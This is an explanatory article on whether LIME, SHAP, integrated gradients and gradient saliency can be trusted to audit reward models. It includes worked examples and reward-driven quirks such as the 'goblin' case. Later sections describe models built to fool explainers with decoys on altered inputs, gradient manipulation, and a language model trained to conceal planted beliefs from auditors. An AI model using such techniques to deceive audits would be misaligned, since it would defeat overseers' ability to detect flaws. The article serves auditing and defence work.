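# Can post-hoc feature attribution be trusted for auditing reward models?

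## Reward models, attribution methods and what an audit must show

A reward model is a learned function that scores the output of an AI system. Developers train the system to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Most reward models today score chatbot responses, but they can also score states in a game. The score substitutes for human judgement because people could not judge every output that training needs. Where the two differ, the trained system tends to produce outputs that score well rather than outputs that people would judge to be good.

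Feature attribution methods aim to explain a single output of a model. They take the model and one input and return a number for each part of the input, meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. The well-known methods (LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients) are post-hoc, meaning they run on a finished model that was not built to explain itself. They were designed mostly with classifiers in mind. An auditor might still use them to learn what a reward model rewards, but whether that is wise depends a good deal on what the auditor hopes to conclude.

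### From preference pairs to behaviour

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. The model is usually a language model with a new final layer. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes this layer as outputting a single number, the reward, instead of predicting the next word.

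To get from rewards to preferences, developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds it up from the idea that every item has a hidden strength p > 0. Item A beats item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as the exponential of a reward, p = exp(r), divide through by exp(r(A)), and the formula becomes

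P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a probability of one half of being preferred. A reward margin of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 0.73, and a margin of 5 raises it to about 0.993. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by lowering the average of −log P(preferred response beats the other) over all pairs. This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

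Only differences enter the formula. Add 10 to the reward of every response to some prompt and no predicted preference changes, so a reward of 5 on its own means nothing. For attribution this turns out to be less of a nuisance than it sounds. Most methods divide up a difference between two rewards, and if both belong to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant cancels. Attributions to words in the response survive the shift. Attributions to words in the *prompt* may not, because the constant can depend on the prompt. (Reward functions can also differ by more than a constant and still train the same policy, which makes trouble for saliency maps of rewards in games.)

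Most of the flaws come from the data. Annotators disagree, work under time pressure, and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The label also doesn't record why an annotator preferred a response. If the better response was also longer, politer and full of bullet points, the pair alone doesn't separate these properties from its quality. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces the weakness of Bradley–Terry models to this missing information, for which the model can only substitute regularities across many similar pairs. Some of those regularities are spurious features, which predict the label in the training data without being a proper reason for it. *SteerRM* (2026) lists length, verbosity, politeness and formatting among the usual ones, and cites the RM-Bench benchmark, where many reward models fall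 to nearly random accuracy on hard test pairs that control for style.

Next, developers train the policy, the AI system whose responses the reward model scores. The classic recipe comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022): fine-tune a language model on demonstrations, train a reward model on rankings of its outputs, then use reinforcement learning to push up the reward. It worked well enough that labelers preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The quantity to maximise, in the form that *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives, is

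average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the one it started with, and β sets the price of moving.

This objective can turn a slight bias in the reward model into a strong bias in the policy. By a standard result, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely at the start, but a spurious feature gives one of them an extra 0.5 of reward. That is a mild preference, equivalent to a 62 per cent chance of winning the comparison. But with β at 0.1, the optimal policy produces the response with the spurious feature exp(5), or about 148, times as often as the other. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so this figure is a rough upper estimate, but the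 shift is in the same direction.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". It then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. The habit also spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting, where that reward had never applied. The post refers only to a "reward signal", which may not have been a Bradley–Terry model, but an audit of any reward model has to consider the same path from reward to behaviour.

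Reward now also comes from sources other than reward models that output a single score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two of them: automatic checks for mathematics and code, and rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model judges one at a time. Rubrics are attractive partly because a reader can see what they reward, whereas someone has to work out afterwards what a single learned score rewards.

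### What counts as a feature, and what counts as its absence

The features in an image are pixels or patches, but text has at least three candidates for features, and the choice among them limits what an attribution can show.

The features in an attribution can be words, tokens or measured properties of the whole response. Words are the easiest to read, but tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes as single units, match the model's input more closely. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies SHAP and LIME to reward models, treating each token as a feature that can be switched on or off. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) defines a feature as any function that turns a prompt and response into a number, and gives length, sycophancy, politeness and hedging as examples.

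Measured properties matter here because many known reward flaws involve them, and no single word carries them. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text data, searched a benchmark of human preferences for features that predict the label. In one of the benchmark's six subsets, nine of the top ten features on the rejected side were properties such as length thresholds and counts of list items, which a search over words and phrases cannot express. An auditor who attributes reward to tokens may see a little credit spread across a long answer and not recognize it as an effect of length. The paper that introduced LIME had already noted a similar problem with images, where highlighting patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

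Measuring what a feature contributed means comparing the input with one where the feature is missing. A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so a baseline has to take its place. For text, the baseline might be a deleted word, a neutral filler token, or a vector of zeros in place of the word's embedding (the list of numbers the network uses to represent it). In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) recommend zeros, reasoning that training tends to shrink the embeddings of unimportant words. They concede that an all-zero input is not a valid text.

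The baseline can also be a set of inputs, with the attribution averaged over it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways of doing this. Removed features can be replaced either with values drawn regardless of the remaining features or only with values that are plausible given those features. The two methods agree when features are independent, but features in prose rarely are.

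### The methods, on one small reward function

Suppose a reward model depends on two features of a response: a, how much of the text is in list form, and b, its length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the reward be

r(a, b) = a + 2b + 2ab

The last term is an interaction that increases the reward for lists in long responses. The response to explain is long and consists entirely of a list, so a = b = 1 and the reward is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The baseline has a = b = 0 and a reward of 0. In the general formulas below, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, M is the number of features and φᵢ is the attribution to feature i.

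**Occlusion** is the simplest idea. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded how the classifier's output changed at each position. When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and with the dog's ball still in view the top label became "tennis ball". The grey square is the baseline. As a formula:

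φᵢ = r(x) − r(x with feature i set to its baseline value)

In the example, a gets r(1,1) − r(0,1) = 5 − 2 = 3, and b gets r(1,1) − r(1,0) = 5 − 1 = 4.

**Gradient saliency** removes nothing. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the model near the input by a linear function and read off the slopes:

φᵢ = ∂r/∂xᵢ, taken at x (often as an absolute value)

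Here ∂r/∂a = 1 + 2b = 3 and ∂r/∂b = 2 + 2a = 4. These match the occlusion scores only because r is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed. If the 2b term were 2b², the gradient for b would be 4b + 2a = 6, while occlusion would still give 4. For text, each word has a gradient for every number in its embedding, so the analyst must also combine these into one score per word.

The gradient method takes little compute because it needs no baseline and only one backward pass through the network. However, it can miss a feature's effect where the output has leveled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and the only feature gets no credit. Auditors of reward models can create the same problem by accident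 if they explain the Bradley–Terry probability P instead of the reward margin, because this multiplies every gradient by P(1 − P). At a margin of 5 that factor is about 0.007, so a feature that strongly affects the reward appears to have almost no effect.

**Integrated gradients**, the proposal of the same paper, gets around flat ground by adding up slopes along the whole straight line from baseline to input:

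φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂r/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), both features equal t. The attribution to a is therefore the integral of 1 + 2t from 0 to 1, which is 1 + 1 = 2, and the attribution to b is the integral of 2 + 2t over the same range, which is 2 + 1 = 3. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are enough for most networks.

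The two numbers add up to 5, the reward minus the baseline reward. This property is called completeness, and for integrated gradients it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The analyst can also use it to check the arithmetic and take more integration steps if the sum is off.

**The Shapley value** reaches completeness by another road. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Let the features join one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in reward when it arrives. Then average over all orders. With S for a set of features already present and v(S) for the reward when all the others are absent,

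φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The example has two orders. If a comes first, it adds 1 − 0 = 1, and b then adds 5 − 1 = 4. If b comes first, it adds 2, and a then adds 5 − 2 = 3. The averages are (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for a and (4 + 2)/2 = 3 for b.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into mainstream machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that give each feature a fixed amount and add the amounts up, only the Shapley value meets three conditions at once: the amounts sum to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes to depend on it more. The theorem does not define "absent". Lundberg and Lee define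 v(S) as the model's average output given the features in S. Because that average is hard to compute, they approximate it by treating features as independent.

A 300-token response has 2³⁰⁰ subsets of tokens, about 10⁹⁰, so nobody computes Shapley values for text exactly. The usual estimation method, KernelSHAP, is adapted from LIME.

**LIME** dates from the year before. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many altered copies of the input with random words deleted, run the model on each, and fit a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original. With zᵢ = 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent, the fit is g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M, and LIME picks the coefficients that minimise

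Σ over copies z of π(z) · (r(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω is a penalty that keeps the explanation short, which for text means capping the number of words it may use. Deleting a word serves as the baseline.

LIME's coefficients for the example change with σ, the penalty and the random sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's choices do not generally produce Shapley values. Their earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), found that replacing LIME's weighting with another noticeably changes how a fit attributes non-linear effects.

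**KernelSHAP** is the same regression with the penalty dropped and the weights fixed. A copy with s of the M features present gets weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The formula is infinite for the empty copy and the full one, which forces the fit to match both exactly. In the example that means φ₀ = 0 and φ(a) + φ(b) = 5. The two remaining copies, (1,0) with reward 1 and (0,1) with reward 2, each get weight ½. So KernelSHAP minimises ½(1 − φ(a))² + ½(2 − φ(b))². Substituting φ(b) = 5 − φ(a) turns this into ½(φ(a) − 1)² + ½(φ(a) − 3)², which is smallest at φ(a) = 2, and so φ(b) = 3. With more features the analyst samples some of the copies and gets an estimate.

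| Method | Role of the baseline | List form (a) | Length (b) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | replaces the one removed feature | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Gradient saliency | none | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | starting point of the path | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shapley value, KernelSHAP | fills in every absent feature | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Every row is correct. Occlusion counts the interaction 2ab twice because removing either feature removes all of it, while Shapley values and integrated gradients split it equally between the two features. An auditor should use 4 to judge how far the reward would fall if the response were shorter, and 3 to judge how the 5 points are divided between the features.

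The two methods agree in the bottom two rows partly by luck. Both split a product evenly when the baseline is zero, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that they differ on the function min(x₁, x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the feature that determines the minimum, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain natural axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave four different sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within some class of methods. These results do not establish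 which axioms suit an audit.

The choice of baseline can change the attributions even more than the choice of method. If the reward function and the response stay the same but the baseline is a short response that is also all list (a = 1, b = 0, reward 1), there are 4 points to explain. Integrated gradients, Shapley and occlusion all give 4 to length and 0 to list form. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case with the function x₁x₂ and conclude that both answers are valid relative to their baselines. That is true, but someone who saw only the 4 and the 0 would think this reward model is indifferent to lists.

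### What an auditor may claim

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. It can easily be one without the other. One way to grade image attributions is to measure how much of the credit falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the model may really be using the surroundings, as in a butterfly image where the leaf also received credit. The distinction matters for audits because an auditor is looking for dependences that make no sense. If a reward model gives higher scores for asterisks, a faithful attribution will credit the asterisks, however implausible that looks. Testing for faithfulness without a known right answer is a research problem in itself.

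Whether or not an attribution is faithful, it can be used to support conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is a lead, which is the conclusion that a feature deserves a closer look. Ribeiro and colleagues found a good lead in a classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94 per cent accuracy, where LIME put weight on words like "Posting" and "Host". The training data confirmed it, since "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the examples and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Leads are often wrong, but a wrong lead does little harm if somebody checks it. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used an automated auditor, without attribution, to run open-ended audits of two models with planted preferences. In roughly a quarter of sessions, the audits reported a "pro-nuclear-energy" bias that nobody had planted.

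A harder claim is that the model relies on a named feature, meaning that changing only that feature would change the reward across the inputs that matter. This is a causal claim, and Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Occlusion does change the input, but it leaves an unnatural sentence with a gap in it, and the reward may drop because of the gap rather than the loss of the feature. Testing one input is also not enough. In the small example, list form is worth 3 points in a long response and 1 in a very short one, so the model's reliance on lists can be measured only for a specified set of responses.

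A striking lead is easily mistaken for proof that a reward model relies on a feature. *UNMASK* found that apologetic refusals were associated with the label in the safety subset of its preference benchmark, with an odds ratio of 161. But the search did not check this association against a reward model, so determining whether a given model learned the shortcut would require a separate experiment. OpenAI came closer to showing reliance in its goblin case by comparing scores for outputs on the same task. However, answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and when OpenAI removed the reward signal, it also filtered creature words out of the training data. The evidence was enough for a developer who wanted to get rid of the goblins, but it falls a little short of proving that the reward depended on the word itself.

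The hardest claim to support is that the model has no serious flaw, because the auditor has to rule out features that nobody has named, on inputs that nobody has tried. Completeness means only that the attributions for one response, in terms of the features the analyst picked, sum exactly to its reward. It can give false comfort because it sounds like a full account of the model. On one subset, *UNMASK* tested 95 candidate features and found none significant. The paper correctly concludes that the search alone cannot show whether there was no surface signal or only none that its features could express. Every clean result from an attribution method has this ambiguity.

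The value of this evidence also depends on who supplies the model. A cooperative developer wants to find the flaw, and can hand over the weights, the training data and the separate reward signals, and rerun training if necessary, as OpenAI could when it audited itself. The flaws in its model are accidental, so they weren't designed to escape a particular explanation method. The situation is different when the developer or the model is concealing something. Researchers have deliberately created a model that does this. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a 2025 auditing game whose organisers trained a language model on 52 false claims about what reward models rate highly (such as chocolate in recipes, even where it is unsuitable), and then trained it to conceal them.

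A dishonest developer's easiest trick is to choose a convenient baseline, which requires no change to the model. In the worked example, the baseline a = 1, b = 0 reduces the credit for list form to zero, yet every number in the resulting document is correct. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the method, the baseline and the sample of prompts before seeing any results. It is much harder to stop a developer who builds the model with the explanation method in mind. LIME and KernelSHAP work by feeding the model altered inputs, which a model can learn to recognise.

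## A biased classifier that LIME and SHAP reported as harmless

Neither LIME nor SHAP checks that a model treats altered copies of an input the way it treats real inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how serious the consequences can be. It started with three heavily biased classifiers, each of which used one sensitive feature and ignored everything else. The first used race to predict reoffending among the 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in the COMPAS data. The second used the share of white residents to predict violent crime in the 1,994 American communities in the Communities and Crime data. The third used gender to predict which of the 1,000 loan applicants in the German Credit data were good customers.

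Slack and colleagues then changed each classifier so that it still used the sensitive feature to decide real cases but used a harmless decoy to decide altered copies. In the first two datasets, the decoy was a random number added to each record. In German Credit, it was an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in the attribution, and the share in which the changed classifier made the same decision as the original.

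| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same decisions, LIME version | Same decisions, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 100% | 80% |

LIME failed almost completely, ranking the decoy first in every case counted in its column. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the change and 0 after it, while the decoy's coefficient went from 0 to 0.42.

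According to the paper's introduction, neither method flagged the sensitive feature for any test case, but in the results SHAP still ranked race first for 16 per cent of COMPAS defendants with one decoy and for a third of them with two. An auditor who read a few dozen of those explanations would probably notice the bias.

A second decoy weakened the deception of SHAP because of completeness, which requires SHAP's attributions to add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline set. A single decoy can absorb that whole difference. In the two-decoy version, the output depended on a combination of the decoys, neither of which was informative alone, so SHAP had to split the credit between them. If the average baseline output is 0.5 and the output to explain is 1, a single decoy gets 0.5, while two decoys get 0.25 each. Any credit that race picks up comes out of the same 0.5, so to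 rank first it needs more than 0.25 against one decoy but only about 0.17 against two equal decoys. LIME's attributions don't have to add up to a fixed total, and the two decoys took its top two places in nearly every case.

SHAP does give race some credit, because the changed classifiers were not perfect at recognising its altered copies. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that the classifiers told LIME's copies from real records with 99 per cent accuracy, but SHAP's with only 71 to 85 per cent. The classifiers can also mistake a real person's record for an altered copy, in which case the decoy's output is used for that person. This explains the last column of the table, where fooling LIME changed no decisions but fooling SHAP changed between 9 and 25 per cent of them. The share can be smaller. In Carmichael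 and Scheirer's version, only 1 to 3 per cent of the Communities and Crime classifiers' decisions changed.

### Inputs that ordinary use never reaches

The altered copies are easy to recognise because LIME and SHAP change features without regard to how they go together. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a model whose inputs are the size and price of houses. To explain its output for a large house, SHAP replaces the price with prices from elsewhere in the data, which produces large houses at very low prices. Slack and colleagues plotted COMPAS records and LIME's altered copies, and the two groups looked very different even in two dimensions. Deleting random words from text produces copies that are at least as odd.

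Such inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model meets in training or use. Ordinary use puts no constraint on what a model does with them. Two models can agree on every real defendant and disagree about all the impossible ones, and nobody who looks only at real decisions can tell them apart. But LIME and SHAP build their attributions largely from the impossible ones. (The same inputs are a fault in deletion tests of faithfulness, and they can distort attributions when nobody has manipulated anything.)

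Changing the settings of the explanation method did not help much. Slack and colleagues varied LIME's distance measure and how quickly its weights fall with distance, and the deception worked equally well. They had prepared their classifiers for a SHAP baseline of 10 cluster centres, but using 5 or 15 made no difference, and a baseline of all zeros made the deception stronger. Switching between LIME and SHAP helped more. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

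### Gradients and heatmaps

Gradient methods don't need altered copies, but they have a similar weakness. Real data usually occupy a thin surface within the space of possible inputs, and a gradient also measures how the output would change if the input left that surface. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from differential geometry to show that the slopes in directions off the surface can take any value without changing the outputs on it.

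In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) tested this on language models. They changed a sentiment classifier so that the first word of a sentence had the highest gradient score in 99.5 per cent of cases, up from 8.3 per cent, while 99 per cent of its predictions stayed the same. The results for integrated gradients changed little, with the first word ranked highest in 2.8 per cent of cases, up from 2.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues explain that this method depends only on a model's outputs, so two models with equal outputs on *all* inputs must get equal attributions. But the path from an all-zero baseline runs through inputs that are not real sentences, and models that agree on real sentences may disagree on these. In a variant of the experiment, the figure for integrated gradients rose to 47.8 per cent.

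An attacker can also manipulate an attribution by changing the input instead of the model. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs imperceptibly so that the attribution for a dog looked like that for a cat. This worked for six attribution methods, including integrated gradients, on 100 images each. Every classification stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

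Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, did much the same to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They shifted its heatmaps towards irrelevant regions while changing no probability by more than 0.004. The overlap between the most important image patches before and after ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, where 1 means no shift, so the effect was strong on some datasets and weak on others. Even a probability change below 0.004 can matter, since cruder attacks in the same paper flipped the prediction while changing probabilities by as little as 0.0014.

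### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to make the altered inputs realistic. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the sampling in LIME and SHAP with generators that learn which feature values occur together, and they trained the deceptive classifiers with the same generators. Two of the three generators made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime, where many of the 100 features are shares that have to add up to one. The third generator made LIME less robust. IME, an older sampling method for Shapley values, was the most resistant to deception, even without modification. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that regulators need good generators and a legal right to the training data.

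*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, lists several other ways to keep the queries close to real data, including a version of SHAP that draws its replacement values from similar inputs and another that fills in artificial features built to preserve correlations. Carmichael and Scheirer mention a version of LIME that an expert constrains by hand, which works but requires domain knowledge.

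Carmichael and Scheirer try to detect the deception rather than prevent it. For each input, their test compares the model's decision with its decisions on the most similar real records. If these decisions differ much more for altered copies than for real inputs, the model is probably treating the copies differently. The test caught every deceptive classifier without flagging an honest one when the threshold was between 0.00 and 0.12 for SHAP or between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. The LIME range is narrow because an honest COMPAS classifier scored 0.11 and a deceptive one on Communities and Crime scored 0.12. This is a problem because an auditor has to set the threshold without knowing which classifiers are deceptive. Auditors can also use the comparison to repair an explanation, by discarding the altered copies that look abnormal before fitting it. In the COMPAS test, this brought race back among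 the most important features.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods by multiplying their scores for each feature. Slack and colleagues had found that LIME keeps working until the classifier recognises altered copies with an F1 score of about 0.8 (1 is perfect) and then fails abruptly, while SHAP starts to weaken at about 0.45 but declines slowly. In a replication on COMPAS, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, and then fell gradually. LIME alone began to fail at roughly the same point in that replication, so SHLIME's advantage over LIME is mainly the slower decline. Chauhan and colleagues tested only classifiers built to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and they say that a fair comparison needs one built to fool the combination. Dombrowski and colleagues' defence computes the attribution on a smoothed version of the network.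 They did test it against an attack that targeted the smoothing, and still found it substantially more robust.

Another approach uses cryptography to make the developer prove that the explanation is genuine. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer keep a model secret while proving that it used one fixed model throughout and ran LIME correctly. For neural networks with two layers of 16 units, which are tiny next to any reward model, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it 0.12 seconds. The proof stops a developer from showing the auditor one model and deploying another. As Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, it does not stop the trick in Slack and colleagues' experiment, where LIME runs correctly on the real model but the model is built to fool it.

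### When the explainer has something to hide

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than any particular attack. They consider a bank that must explain a refused loan to an applicant who may sue. The explanation is useful to the applicant only if it is correct. But a complicated model has many plausible attributions and no single correct one, so the bank can get one that suits it without cheating, through defensible choices of method, settings, reference data or even model. In their toy example, computing SHAP against one group instead of the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

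To check whether the bank's explanations match its model, an examiner has to query the model. In the paper's words, "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless," because the examiner can then test the model for discrimination directly.

Anyone who tabulated the COMPAS classifier's decisions on real defendants by race would have seen the bias. No decoy could have hidden it, because the deception depends on leaving the decisions on real defendants unchanged.

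That test works well because the examiner already suspects race. People turn to attribution largely when they don't know what to suspect, and Bordt and colleagues say little about how a direct test would find an unexpected flaw. They accept tests that resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. So their argument counts much more against explanations that the audited party supplies than against attribution in general. Slack and colleagues' result partly extends the concern to attribution that examiners run themselves. Their classifiers would fool an examiner who ran LIME personally with the default settings, so independence is not enough if the queries are easy to recognise.

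Later work has mostly supported the pessimistic view of supplied explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) considers auditors who can only collect decisions with their explanations and check them for consistency. The number of queries they need can become impractically large when inputs have many features. *XAudit* (2022) shows that explanations can be very helpful in audits of linear classifiers, but those explanations are counterfactuals, which give a nearby input that would have received a different decision, rather than attributions. A linear classifier is also far simpler than a reward model.

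### From classifiers to reward models

None of these experiments used a reward model. The closest is Wang and colleagues' work on text classifiers, which were fine-tuned language models, as most reward models are. The weakness should carry over, since LIME and SHAP also query reward models using text with random words missing. Hiding a bias may be harder in a reward model, however, because it has to score the policy's responses during training, and these differ from the responses in the preference data. A reward model that behaved differently on strange text might therefore distort the policy's training in a way that people could detect, although text with random words missing is probably strange in a different way from anything a policy writes.

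The larger difference is motive. Bordt and colleagues count model debugging as a cooperative context, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, and a developer looking for flaws in its own reward model is debugging. The developer's incentives change when it has to satisfy a regulator or a customer, or when the team that built the reward model also has to certify it. In those cases, an outside auditor should treat any attribution the developer supplies as part of the developer's case for the model, not as independent evidence.

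Such an auditor can still use attribution if they take some precautions. The developer should commit to one fixed model before learning which prompts, baseline and method the auditor will use. The auditor's queries must also be realistic, because a different number of clusters or a baseline of zeros would not have exposed Slack and colleagues' classifiers. For text, this means replacing words with plausible alternatives instead of deleting them. The auditor can also compare rewards for altered responses with rewards for similar real ones, as Carmichael and Scheirer did with decisions. Their test handles numerical outputs by sorting them into bins, but it needs a measure of which responses are similar. They tried it only on tables of personal and census data. The auditor should publish these choices with the results, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this. They trace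 manipulation and several other failures of attribution to assumptions that usually go unstated.

A developer who isn't trying to hide bias can skip most of these precautions but still has to pick an attribution method, and different methods can produce different results for the same model.

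## Six explanation methods applied to the same predictions

People who use attribution at work often get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84 per cent) had often seen the results disagree. The interviewees came from the companies' explainable machine learning groups and mailing lists, so these figures describe heavy users of the methods rather than data scientists in general.

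The interviewees said explanations disagreed when they differed in which features came out on top, whether each one pushed the output up or down, or how the features ranked. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees didn't treat different numbers as disagreement. All but one said that numbers from different methods aren't comparable, since LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns shares of an output.

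### Measuring the disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The first four compare the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign, in each of two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same rank.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
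- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign.

The other two measures can cover all the features. Spearman's rank correlation ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both explanations.

Rank agreement is strict. Suppose one method lists eleven words, and another puts a new word first and moves the rest down one place, dropping the last. The lists share ten of their eleven words, so feature agreement is 0.91, but rank agreement is 0. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version that gives partial credit for nearby ranks. It would give 0.83 here, and it also showed more agreement on their data.

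The team compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient saliency, integrated gradients, gradient times input and SmoothGrad. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. In the 2024 journal version, the team applied these methods to six kinds of model. Four used tabular data (COMPAS and German Credit), one sorted news sentences by topic, and one recognised objects in photographs. The gradient methods don't work on tree-based models, so the team used only LIME and KernelSHAP on those.

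| Data | Methods compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | all 15 pairs | rank correlation | negative for several defendants in 14 pairs |
| News sentences | most pairs | rank agreement, top 11 words | below 0.1 |
| News sentences | gradient, gradient times input | feature agreement, top 11 words | 0.61 |
| News sentences | LIME with the other methods | average rank correlation | 0.27 |
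| News sentences | KernelSHAP with the other methods | average rank correlation | 0.11 |
| Photographs, by segment | LIME, KernelSHAP | rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | rank correlation | 0.001 |

Random noise explains little of this, because Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing or used far more samples than the methods' inventors recommend.

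Feature agreement was among the higher measures on COMPAS, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the team compared the top five features out of only seven. Two random lists of five would share 3.6 features on average, for a feature agreement of 0.71. The team treats anything below 0.75 as real disagreement, so two methods could reach that threshold while agreeing only slightly more than random lists would.

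The near-perfect agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs also depends on what counts as a feature. The features were segments from maps that outline whole objects, so most photographs probably had only a few to rank. On text, where each word was a feature, KernelSHAP agreed poorly with the other methods. Responses scored by a reward model are usually much longer than a news sentence, but the extra length may not increase disagreement much. In extra tests on tables with up to 128 features, disagreement did not rise drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed less with the other methods on the largest table.

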